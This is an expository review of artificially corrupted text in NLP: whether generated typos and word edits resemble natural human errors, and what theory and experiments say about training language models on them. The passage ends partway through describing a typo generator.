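# Whether artificially corrupted text lies within the natural data distribution, and whether training on it helps language models

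## What it means for corrupted text to be in-distribution

In research on language models, corrupted text means text that someone has deliberately damaged, usually with a short program that swaps letters, drops words or replaces one word with another. Researchers use it to test how much worse a trained model's answers get, and they add it to training data in the hope that the model will cope better with the careless writing of real people. Both uses depend on the damage resembling what people actually write.

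A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, typically by predicting each token from the tokens before it. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words are split into several. Training has two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens in a large body of general text, much of it from the web. During fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as translating, answering questions or sorting reviews into positive and negative.

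Misspellings cause problems as early as tokenization. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, give an example in which "used" is one token and "purchase" is two, "purcha" and "se". When the letters are scrambled, "uesd" is split into "u", "es" and "d", and "pchasure" into "p", "cha" and "sure". A person sees two slightly misspelled words, but the model receives a longer and quite different sequence, which now contains "sure", a common word unrelated to buying.

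### The main kinds of damage

The table applies the usual corruptions to one sentence: "The doctor did not send the patient home."

| Corruption | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Letter swap | The dcotor did not send the patient home. | kept |
| Letter deletion | The docor did not send the patient home. | kept |
| Letter insertion | The docktor did not send the patient home. | kept |
| Keyboard substitution | The dovtor did not send the patient home. | kept |
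| Scrambling inside words | The dtcoor did not sned the paietnt hmoe. | kept, with effort |
| Synonym replacement | The physician did not send the patient home. | kept |
| Word swap | The patient did not send the doctor home. | changed |
| Word deletion | The doctor did send the patient home. | reversed |
| Masking | The doctor did not ____ the patient home. | partly lost |

A program applies such edits at a chosen rate, such as 10% of the words, and usually picks the words at random. Keyboard substitution is slightly more selective than the other letter edits because it replaces a letter with one of its neighbours on the keyboard. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) extends this to the keyboard layouts of different languages. A good synonym replacement leaves a sentence that anyone might have written, with no visible sign of corruption.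 Masking, at the other extreme, replaces a word with a placeholder. People do not write like that, but some training methods depend on it.

### Rare, impossible and merely unusual

A probability distribution over text assigns a probability to every possible text. The training distribution is the one from which a model's training examples come. An input is in-distribution if it also comes from that distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. However, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports little consensus on a formal definition, and D'Angelo and Henning (2021) find pitfalls in the obvious candidates in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*.

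*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) draws the most useful distinction, although it studies robotics and numerical prediction rather than typos. It separates test inputs within the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that can occur under it, from inputs outside that support. Suppose that a misspelling makes up one word in 10,000 in the training distribution and one in ten at test time. The test distribution differs from the training distribution but stays within its support, so the model has had some examples to learn from. The ratio between the two frequencies is 1,000, which is large but finite, and theory can give guarantees when that ratio is bounded. If the misspelling instead had probability zero in training, the ratio would be undefined and the input would be out of support. Without further assumptions, the model's performance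 on it could then be arbitrarily bad.

Netanyahu and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which each part of an input is familiar but the combination is new. Much corrupted text plausibly fits this case. Web text contains the misspelling "recieve" and passages of contract law, but the model's training data may not include "recieve" in a passage of contract law.

Almost any string could turn up somewhere in web-scale training data, so counting an input as OOD only when it is impossible is nearly useless. It makes more sense to also count inputs so improbable that the model had almost nothing to learn from. Even then, low probability by itself is a poor guide. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) illustrates this with a clean text in which each sentence independently has a small chance of getting a typo. With 1,000 sentences and a 2% chance, a typical text has about 20 typos.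 The single most probable text has none, because the probability of an error is spread over all the possible errors, but the chance of drawing that text is only 0.98 to the power 1,000, or about two in a billion. D'Angelo and Henning also warn that a rule that accepts every input above some threshold of probability density can admit inputs from regions where the true distribution has no probability.

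### Which distribution?

A typo can only be out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to a particular distribution. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 25-million-parameter model only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos. For that model, any typo is OOD. They used this artificial setting because, they say, true OOD data is hard to define for a heavily pretrained model. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this difficulty to the training corpora, which are so large that nobody can say precisely what they leave out.

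We can at least count errors in the kind of text used to train language models. In *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020) had two trained annotators correct 13,574 sentences from 1,078 randomly chosen websites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, then compared the result with existing corpora. The figures below are spelling errors per 10,000 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). The last row is simple arithmetic, included for scale.

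| Text | Spelling errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Government, educational and similar websites | 2.4 |
| Other websites | 3.8 |
| Journal articles, mostly physics and mathematics | 5.1 |
| Essays by native English-speaking students | 51.0 |
| Informal posts on Yahoo Answers | 68.0 |
| English learners' sentences for a language exam | 242.5 |
| Clean text after a program damages one word in ten | about 1,000 |

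About a quarter of the web sentences contained an error, mostly in punctuation or grammar. Spelling errors were rare. The raw web is probably messier, since Flachs and colleagues removed incomplete sentences before counting. Their annotators also agreed only moderately about which sentences were wrong. Typos are a small fraction of the words in pretraining text, but at 3.8 per 10,000 words, a trillion-word corpus would still contain some 380 million of them. In the terms of Netanyahu and colleagues, ordinary misspellings are well inside the support, at a low density.

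People make more mistakes when typing to a machine, though the available figures measure different things. Microsoft's *Speller100*, a 2021 account of spelling correction in Bing, reports misspellings in about 15% of search queries. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot with only 96 users, found spelling errors in 9% of sampled free-form questions. Both figures count messages, so the rate per word must be lower. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites earlier research finding that roughly a quarter of the words in text messages depart from standard spelling, and it treats a corruption rate of about 30% as closest to authentic user text. Those rates seem high for typos, but a nonstandard spelling may be deliberate. The same paper also cites a count in which a quarter of the words on Twitter were missing from a dictionary, against 17% in edited English, so a good part of the Twitter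 figure is presumably names and rare words.

Curated datasets are a third environment, and often the cleanest. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) points out that researchers had been evaluating dual encoders, a family of search models, only on clean, curated questions, although real users make typos. For such a model, misspelled questions can be rare in pretraining, absent from fine-tuning and routine in use. Calling them "out-of-distribution" is therefore not very informative without specifying which of these distributions is meant.

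### Synthetic, hybrid and natural errors

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, sort errors by where they come from. Synthetic errors are invented by a program. Natural errors occurred spontaneously and remain in the text where researchers found them. Hybrid errors are genuine human misspellings that a program takes from a list and inserts into other text. Earlier work distinguished only natural and synthetic errors, and Sperduti and Moreo added the third class because much of what was called "natural" consisted of such insertions.

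The confusion persists. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collects real typos from Wikipedia revision histories, then replaces randomly chosen words in test sentences with their misspelled versions. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) uses the same list of typos and classifies the result as "human-like noise", while its synthetic noise consists of random punctuation marks. In both papers the misspellings are real, but a program chooses which words to misspell and how many. The toolkit *TextFlint* (2021) also mixes the two classes, with one function that substitutes a word's typical misspelling ("difinately" for "definitely") and another that edits a random letter ("Irland" for "Ireland").

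Most single-edit misspellings that a program generates could plausibly occur naturally, and nobody who finds "mispell" in a file can tell whether a person or a program left out the letter. Sperduti and Moreo say this of any generated misspelling, and so do not regard the boundary between natural and artificial misspellings as sharp. Their claim is too strong, because their own catalogue includes "pseilmls", a full permutation of "misspell" that is hard to imagine anyone typing.

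Looking at strings one by one cannot settle whether corrupted text is natural. Every string a program produces could be one that some person has written, yet the collection as a whole could still look unlike human writing. *GitHub Typo Corpus* (2019) objects to generated errors because they are not guaranteed to match the range and distribution of human ones.

Whether corrupted text is in-distribution depends partly on the type of error. An eight-letter word has 200 neighbours that differ from it in a single letter (eight positions, 25 other letters) and up to 720 arrangements if the first and last letters stay put. A simple program makes all of these errors equally likely, but people make some more often than others. Sperduti and Moreo mention "de" for "the" as a typical slip of native Spanish speakers. Heigold and colleagues found that a difference in error type between training and testing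 could hurt a model's performance more than a difference in the number of errors.

Artificially corrupted text also differs from natural text in its error rate. A program that damages one word in ten makes errors at about 260 times the rate found on ordinary websites and four times that of the worst learner corpus in the table above. Sperduti and Moreo explain that researchers do this because misspellings are uncommon in real text, so a test at the natural rate would contain too few to measure anything. Collections of natural errors also have inflated error rates, though less so, because their makers scan large amounts of text and keep the entries that contain a mistake.

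The effect of a typo also depends on which word it changes. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* separates background features, such as style, which do not depend on the correct label, from semantic features, which do. In a restaurant review, a typo in "waiter" changes only background features, but a typo in "terrible" can turn the word that decides the label into one the model has rarely seen. For this reason, *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classes some letter edits as semantic shifts. A program that picks words without regard to their role will corrupt both kinds, in proportions that may not match those of human typos.

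### When the right answer changes

Most work on corrupted text assumes that corruption doesn't change the correct answer, which Li and colleagues call the label-preserving assumption. Under this assumption, a model that changes its prediction when the text is corrupted has made a mistake, and a corrupted training example can keep its original label.

The assumption can fail even when the change is small. In an example from Heigold and colleagues, swapping neighbouring letters turns "on" into "no" and a charge of $10.74 into $1.074. A careful reader can recover the preposition from context, but not the price. Reordering words is riskier still. Li and colleagues describe a dataset that uses scrambled word order to produce pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the task. Deleting "not" from the sentence about the doctor does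 not change how a program would sort it by topic, but it reverses the answer to whether the patient went home.

The word "noise" also covers wrong labels, which are a separate matter from corrupted text. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the two. In one condition, a complaint about terrible food has typos in 10% of its words but keeps its correct label, "negative". In the other, the text is unchanged but the label is wrongly switched to "positive". Only the typos make the input unusual, so evidence about one kind of noise is weak evidence about the other.

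### Two measures and three questions

BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 based on how many word sequences it shares with a human translation. Researchers measure the harm from corruption by how far a system's BLEU score drops from clean to corrupted input.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

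Whether corrupted text is realistic and whether it is useful for training are separate questions, because a model may benefit from training on text that no person would write and may learn nothing new from text that people write every day. The first question is whether corrupted text lies within a distribution of natural text, and which one. The second is whether training on it improves a model's behaviour on text that people wrote. A third is how to find the inputs that a given model treats as out-of-distribution.

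## What theory predicts about training on corrupted text

Suppose a developer trains a model on a mixture of ordinary and corrupted text. Let p(x) be the probability of the string x under the natural distribution, q(x) its probability as output of the corruption program, and a the share of corrupted examples. The training distribution is then

m(x) = (1 − a) p(x) + a q(x).

Each example also has a label, such as a sentiment or a translation, and a corrupted copy usually keeps the label of its original. With unlimited data, and enough flexibility to treat every string separately, a model would learn for each string the mix of labels that accompanies it in training. The corruption program supplies this share of the string's occurrences:

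s(x) = a q(x) / [(1 − a) p(x) + a q(x)].

If the program never produces a string that also occurs naturally, q(x) is zero for every natural string, and so is s(x). The ideal prediction on natural text is then the same as it would be without the corrupted examples, no matter how many there are. Any help or harm has to come from differences between real training and this ideal. Real training sets are finite, and a real model uses the same parameters for all inputs, so learning from one string changes its predictions on others.

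Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, start from the same mixture and the same assumption of no overlap. They use the argument to explain why a model can learn English and French together without either harming the other, although those languages do overlap slightly, since "pain" is a word in both. They also pretrained small GPT-2-type models on web text with sequences of random tokens added. When gibberish made up 20% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%, partly because the models were trained on less clean text in the same number of steps.

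### When a corrupted string is also a real one

Typos overlap with natural text much more than gibberish does. For example, swapping two letters in "order from" gives "order form", a valid phrase with a different translation. Suppose "order form" has a natural probability of 10⁻⁶, the program produces it from "order from" with probability 10⁻⁷, and 40% of the training examples are corrupted. Then s(x) is 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ divided by (0.6 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.4 × 10⁻⁷), or about 6%. This is the share of training occurrences of "order form" that are paired with the translation of "order from".

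A leak of 6% rarely changes the most likely answer. But if the natural probability were 10⁻⁹, with everything else the same, the leak would exceed 98%, and the ideal model would learn the wrong translation. The danger is greatest for rare strings that look like common ones. The same holds if trainers relabel corrupted copies as "uncertain", because the model also becomes less sure of real strings identical to those copies.

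The leak can sometimes help. People do type "order form" when they mean "order from", and this error may be more common in search queries than in a curated training set. If so, the corrupted examples move the model towards the right mix of answers for its users.

A model that predicts the next token often lacks the information to distinguish a corrupted document from a clean one, because the two look alike until the first error. Suppose that 40% of documents have errors in one word in ten and the rest have none. At the first word, the ideal model gives a 4% probability to a corrupted word. After 50 clean words, the document is almost certainly clean, and that probability drops to about 0.03%. Trainers can avoid teaching the model to produce errors by corrupting only the input and keeping the original tokens as the targets.

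### Noise as a penalty on large weights

Shared parameters are easiest to study in a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Write its prediction as w·x, the correct answer as t, and the loss as the squared difference between them. Now add to x a random vector ξ with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and variance η². The loss becomes

(w·x + w·ξ − t)² = (w·x − t)² + 2(w·x − t)(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)².

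On average over the noise, the middle term vanishes, because ξ has mean zero. The last term averages to η² times the sum of the squared weights, so

average loss = (w·x − t)² + η²‖w‖².

This is the loss used in ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. Suppose a model has a single input that is always 1 or −1, and the correct answer is twice the input. Ordinary training gives a weight of 2. If noise of variance 0.25 is added to the input, training minimises (w − 2)² + 0.25w² and gives a weight of 1.6, so the model predicts 1.6 where the answer is 2. With unlimited clean data, this only makes the predictions worse. But when there are only a few unreliable observations, smaller weights often reduce the error on new data because they fit chance patterns in the sample less closely.

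Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding noise to a neural network's inputs acts as a penalty on the squared slope of the output with respect to each input. For a linear model, this penalty is the squared weight, and the result is exact for noise of any size. For neural networks in general, the noise must be small because Bishop drops the higher-order terms of a Taylor expansion. The general result also relies on a large dataset and a network flexible enough to come close to the best possible solution.

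### From numbers to words

Text has no equivalent of small Gaussian noise. Changing "waiter" to "water" removes only one letter, but it gives the model a different token and therefore a different vector. Bishop's expansion does not cover this case because the change in the vector is neither small nor centred on zero.

Some of the logic survives. Take a linear model that scores a review by adding up one weight for each word in it, and delete each word independently with probability δ. The average squared loss works out as

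((1 − δ) w·x − t)² + δ(1 − δ) × (sum of the squared weights of the words present).

Deletion again penalizes large weights, but the penalty now depends on which words occur. If the model puts a weight of −4 on "terrible" alone, deletion at 10% gives a penalty of 0.09 × 16 = 1.44. In a review that also contains "inedible", a weight of −2 on each word gives the same score with half the penalty. Deletion thus favours models that spread their evidence over several words, and misspelling one of those words should affect such models less.

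Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, found a closer match for next-word prediction. Their starting point is the bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one by counting pairs. If "Dumpty" always follows "Humpty" in the training text, the counts give "Humpty fell" a probability of zero. The classical remedy, called smoothing, mixes in some of each word's overall frequency. Xie and colleagues instead replace the previous word, with probability γ, by a random word drawn according to overall frequency, and leave the word to be predicted alone. Counting pairs in the noised text then gives, on average,

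(1 − γ) × p(next word | previous word) + γ × p(next word),

which is exactly a smoothed bigram model. With γ at 0.1 and "fell" making up one word in 10,000, the probability of "fell" after "Humpty" goes from zero to one in 100,000. This is the leak from the translation example again, since a share γ of the noised occurrences of "Humpty" come with some other word's continuation. Here the leak is useful, because it supplies a rough guess for pairs that the training text was too small to contain.

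A fixed noise rate γ smooths "Humpty Dumpty" as much as any other word pair. Xie and colleagues therefore multiply γ by the number of different words that follow the previous word, divided by the number of times the previous word occurs. If "Humpty" occurs 20 times and "Dumpty" follows every time, the noise rate falls to γ/20. They also choose replacement words according to how many different words come before them, so "Francisco", which is frequent but nearly always follows "San", is seldom chosen. Both ideas come from Kneser–Ney smoothing, one of the best classical smoothing methods.

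Neural networks do not store counts, so the equivalence is only an analogy for them. Xie and colleagues tested it on LSTMs, the recurrent networks then in common use. They compared two models with nearly the same overall perplexity, one trained with noise and one without. On word pairs that never occurred in training, the model trained with noise had the lower perplexity (2,612 against 2,881), as the smoothing account predicts. *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) later derived a penalty on squared weights from the same noising method, which connects the method to Bishop's result.

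*Induced Model Matching* (Muneeb and Ohannessian, 2024) shows that when only the context is noised, the equivalence holds for a constant noise rate and replacements drawn by overall frequency, but not for the refined scheme. The paper also proves that noising can miss the true model even with infinite data. In its counterexample, the word two places back predicts the next word with 99% certainty, while the previous word alone predicts it with only 57%. Noising pulls the model towards the 57%. If that pull has a weight of 0.2, the best solution is (0.99 + 0.2 × 0.57) / 1.2, or 92%, and more data will not bring it closer to 99%.

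Muneeb and Ohannessian note that reducing the noise over time could avoid this. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) does something similar, applying token noise only in the first half of training.

### Neighbours and consistency

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, proposed a more general description. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the training examples. Their method replaces each example with a cloud of neighbours that share its label, and minimises the average loss over the clouds. For text, let q(x′ | xᵢ) be the probability that the program turns example xᵢ into x′. The vicinal risk of a model f on n examples is then

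(1/n) Σᵢ Σ q(x′ | xᵢ) × loss(f(x′), yᵢ),

where the inner sum runs over all the corrupted versions x′. Gaussian clouds around the inputs of a linear model give ridge regression again.

Chapelle and colleagues argue that training on a cloud of points around each example can work for either of two reasons. The clouds together may approximate the real distribution well, or the model may be too limited to overfit. A large language model can memorise a great deal, so by this reasoning realistic corruption should matter more. They said they had no full theory, and Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018) later studied bounds on the method's error on new data. In the original experiments, the benefit did not consistently grow or shrink as the amount of data increased. On a breast cancer dataset with 10 training examples, clouds of varying width gave an error of 9.6%, against 11.1% for a support vector machine,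 a standard classifier. With 80 examples, the gap narrowed to 3.7% against 4.0%. On handwritten digits, the gap widened from 2.54% against 3.34% with 500 examples to 1.96% against 2.94% with 2,000.

Plain augmentation, the usual way to approximate this risk, trains the model to give the original label on each corrupted copy. Consistency regularisation penalises it for changing its answer. If xᵢⱼ is the j-th corrupted copy of xᵢ, the two quantities to minimise are

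plain augmentation: Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ loss(f(xᵢⱼ), yᵢ)

consistency regularisation: Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ difference(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢⱼ))

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty uses no labels, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled text. Chapelle and colleagues already used such a term for unlabelled points.

For a linear model with squared loss and Gaussian noise, plain augmentation and the consistency penalty both average out to a ridge penalty, and a suitable λ makes them identical. They differ when each example has only a few copies. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares them in linear regression with label-preserving changes, using a version of the penalty that compares internal representations. Suppose the input has d dimensions, the changes affect r of them, and the N labels have noise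 of variance σ². The expected excess error is (d − r)σ²/N with a strictly enforced penalty, and between that and dσ²/N with plain augmentation. With 30 dimensions, 20 of them affected, 50 examples and σ² = 1, the error is 0.2 with the penalty and between 0.2 and 0.6 with plain augmentation. The penalty removes the affected directions from the problem, whereas a model trained with plain augmentation has to learn from noisy labels that they are irrelevant. Yang and colleagues measure this error on original and altered inputs together, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain on the originals alone.

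Strict consistency is risky when corruption can change the right answer. If training includes "cat", "cot", "dot" and "dog", and the program can substitute any letter, an infinite λ forces the model to treat all four alike. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites a study in which a significant portion of text changes meant to preserve the label did not. Yang and colleagues recommend a finite λ when labels may change, and in their simulation a well-chosen one still beat plain augmentation.

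### How correct extra examples can do harm

So far the harm has come from wrong labels or from pulling a model away from the truth. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that perturbed examples can raise the error on ordinary inputs even when their labels are correct. A small version of the paper's example needs only three weights.

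Suppose a linear model's true weights are (2, 0, 2) and the labels have no noise. The only training example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. If training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, the result is (0, 0, 2). A perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 2, is then added to the training data. It requires the first two weights to add up to 2 but doesn't determine how to divide that total between them. The set with the smallest sum of squares that fits both examples is (1, 1, 2). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct before, is now wrong.

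That trade can help or hurt, depending on how much each feature varies in ordinary inputs. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variances v₁, v₂ and v₃, the average squared error is v₁ times the squared error in the first weight, plus the corresponding terms for the other two. The third weight is always correct here, so its term is zero. In the table, v₁ is 1.

| Training | Weights learned | Error if v₂ = 10 | Error if v₂ = 1 |
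|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| With the perturbed copy | (1, 1, 2) | 11 | 2 |
| With a second perturbed copy, (1, −1, 0) | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| With the remedy described below | (1.82, 0.18, 2) or (1, 1, 2) | 0.36 | 2 |

If the true weights w₁ and w₂ are positive, the first perturbed copy does harm exactly when v₂(w₁ − 3w₂) is greater than v₁(3w₁ − w₂). The same condition applies here, where w₂ is zero. In the first error column, the left side is 20 and the right side is 6, so the copy does harm. In the second, the left side is 2, which is not greater than the right side, so the copy does no harm.

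Raghunathan and colleagues prove that augmentation is safe in this kind of model if the data vary equally in all directions, or if the augmented examples cover every direction. Language is unlikely to meet the first condition, because some words are thousands of times as common as others. The second condition becomes easier to meet with more data, and in their image experiments the harm shrank as the number of labelled examples grew.

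In their remedy, robust self-training, a first model trained only on the original examples labels a large collection of unlabelled inputs. A second model then learns to reproduce those labels as closely as possible while giving each input and its perturbed copies the same answer. In the small example, suppose all perturbations move inputs along the line from (0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0). The second model must still make its first two weights add up to 2. But the second feature varies a lot across the unlabelled inputs, so a wrong weight there would produce many disagreements with the first model. When v₂ is 10, the best compromise sets the first two weights to 20/11 and 2/11, and the error falls to 0.36.

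Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without label noise and with infinite unlabelled data, this method never does worse on ordinary inputs than the first model. On real images, it reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. A model trained in the standard way classified 95.2% of ordinary test images correctly. Training on worst-case perturbations lowered this to 87.3%, and adding 500,000 unlabelled images to that training raised it to 91.8%.

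### Which assumptions hold for large pretrained models

The no-overlap assumption suits random gibberish but fails for typos, because ordinary misspellings occur in web text and many single-letter edits produce real words. The assumption of unlimited data comes closest to holding when a model reads a huge corpus once, and it fails for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. The assumption that a model treats every string separately never holds. The theorems are also about loss, and a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. Ru and colleagues found that one kind of noise left a lower loss on clean text than another, yet simple linear classifiers built on that model's features were less accurate.

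Bishop's small-noise condition can hold for noise that developers add to a model's internal vectors, but not for replaced tokens. The smoothing result is exact only for models based on counts. Raghunathan and colleagues assume a linear model trained from scratch in a way that favors small weights. Fine-tuning instead starts from pretrained weights that already reflect which features are common in language. Starting from these weights might protect against the harm in their example, but their theorem does not cover that case. Their remedy also requires unlabelled data, but this condition is easier to meet because ordinary text is plentiful for many tasks.

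Developers are running short of new text and repeating what they have, which has recently moved pretraining closer to the conditions in which noise should help. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on only 75 million tokens. Without noise, its loss on unseen text reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes, then rose. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary, while keeping the original tokens as targets, lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to 28 passes. These replacements look nothing like human mistakes, so realism cannot explain the gain. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) also reports that modest masking of the input helps ordinary language models when data is scarce, but that performance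 collapses when the masking is too heavy.

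## Generated errors compared with human ones

The fairest way to compare a typo program with people is to have both add errors to the same sentences. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) did this with 1,190 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. It added errors only to the questions, because users type the question but not the passage.

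Three people retyped the questions. They could see the original but not their own typing, so they could not correct it. About 52% of the retyped questions differ from the original by at least one character. For each word, the program had a 25% chance of replacing a random letter with a neighbour from the same row of the keyboard. A person retyped one question as "WHat has a Lama determied to do?" and the program changed the same question to "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?"

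For speech, three people read the questions aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed them. The artificial version replaced the people with a text-to-speech system. For translation, professional translators had written the questions in ten other languages, and Google's translation engine translated them back into English. The artificial version used machine translation in both directions, from English into German and back.

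The table shows how many F1 points each model lost. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained models from 2018 and 2019, and the other two are older designs. The human translations in the last column are from German.

| Model | Clean score | Typing: program | Typing: people | Speech: program | Speech: people | Translation: program | Translation: people |
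|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Average | 79.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The program's typos lowered scores more than four times as much as human typos did, but its imitation of speech lowered them less than half as much as real speech. The four models still ranked in the same order on all six damaged sets. A developer who compared them on artificial errors would therefore have picked the right model but poorly estimated how well it would handle real ones.

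### Matching the error rates

Ravichander and colleagues did not match the error rates of the generated and human sets. About 24% of the words were wrong in the text with generated typing errors, against 7% in the text with human ones. For speech, the rates were 17% with artificial voices and 31% with human voices. In both cases, the set that did more harm also contained more errors.

Dividing each average loss by its error rate removes most of the gap. For each percentage point of wrong words, the loss was 0.46 points with the program's typos and 0.32 with human typos, so a generated typo was about 1.4 times as harmful as a human one. For speech, human errors were more harmful than generated ones, by about the same factor.

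This calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of errors, but it probably grows more slowly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) applied letter edits to a dataset of questions to be sorted into 50 types. BERT's score fell by an average of 15.8 points when they allowed one edit per question and by 18.3 when they allowed four. If the same holds in NoiseQA, the factor of 1.4 is too low, because the calculation understates the harm per error in the heavily damaged sets.

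NoiseQA also tests hybrid errors. Ravichander and colleagues inserted misspellings from a Wikipedia list into 2,716 questions that contained at least one listed word, and BERT's score fell by 6.1 points. It fell by only 2.8 points on the retyped questions, but almost half of those had no errors, so the drop on the questions with an error must have averaged about 5.5 points. Hybrid and human errors were therefore about equally harmful per damaged question here, though the two sets contain different questions.

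Sperduti and Moreo conclude from NoiseQA that synthetic misspellings generally do more harm than natural ones. For typing, most of that difference comes from the error rate. They also cite a 2007 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which simple classifiers performed better on real call-centre logs, emails and text messages than on text with generated errors. Real users kept repeating their own mistakes and abbreviations, which gave the classifiers patterns to learn that are lost when a program generates each error independently.

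Moradi and Samwald found the opposite ranking. On the question-sorting task, BERT scored 90.4 on clean text, between 76.1 and 78.8 after a random letter edit, and 58.4 after a word was replaced with a common human misspelling. The human misspellings were also the most harmful letter-level change for the other three models and on the other four tasks. The choice of words may explain this. A random edit can fall on almost any word, while the human misspellings come from a list of hard-to-spell words, such as "fluorescent", which may carry more of a question's meaning. The test questions may also have differed, because the program can alter only questions that contain a listed word.

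### Which mistakes people make, and where

Even if the NoiseQA program made errors at the same rate as people, it would make the wrong kinds. Ravichander and colleagues examined 150 questions that people had posted on Yahoo Answers, set aside deliberate spellings such as "thanx" and "sooo", and sorted the remaining 124 errors. The last column gives the errors they attributed to typing slips rather than to mistaken beliefs about spelling.

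| Error | Example | Number | Slips of the fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe missing or added | it's → its | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong spacing | a lot → alot | 18 | 4 |
| Missing letter | school → schol | 18 | 10 |
| Other wrong letter | warranty → warrenty | 12 | 2 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | type → tpye | 11 | 9 |
| Extra letter | answer → asnswer | 9 | 5 |
| Neighbouring key pressed | of → if | 1 | 1 |

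The NoiseQA program generates only neighbouring-key errors, which account for one in 124 human errors. Three quarters of the human errors may not be typing slips. That share depends partly on how the errors were classified, because Ravichander and colleagues counted every apostrophe error as possibly intended, and some of those writers surely just missed the key.

The retyped questions are also an imperfect sample of human error. Ravichander and colleagues had typists copy correctly spelled text because this suppresses mistakes like "warrenty". But the typists could not fix their slips, whereas most people do so before sending a question. Microsoft reports misspellings in about 15% of search queries, while 52% of the retyped questions differed from the originals, although queries are also shorter.

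The harm also depends on which words contain the errors. BERT lost 11.7 points when Ravichander and colleagues damaged every noun and adjective, and 6.7 when they damaged every conjunction, pronoun and article, though the two conditions did not necessarily change the same number of words. Many of the Yahoo examples involve short, common words ("its", "to", "alot", "if"), and errors in these probably do less harm than errors in words that name the question's topic.

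### A generator based on typing

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* describes a more careful program, MulTypo, based on research into how people type. The sentence "The doctor did not send the patient home" can illustrate its steps.

1. The program multiplies the chosen typo rate by the number of words and rounds the result. At 10%, eight words give 0.8, so the sentence gets one typo.
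2. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words attract more typos. "Patient" has a 16.5% chance and "not" has 10.8%, where a uniform choice would give each word 12.5%. The program skips one-letter words and anything containing a number, whether in digits or in words like "three".
3. Within the word, it picks a letter. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights rising evenly in between. In "doctor", the first "o" has a 13% chance, the "t" 20% and the final "r" 27%.
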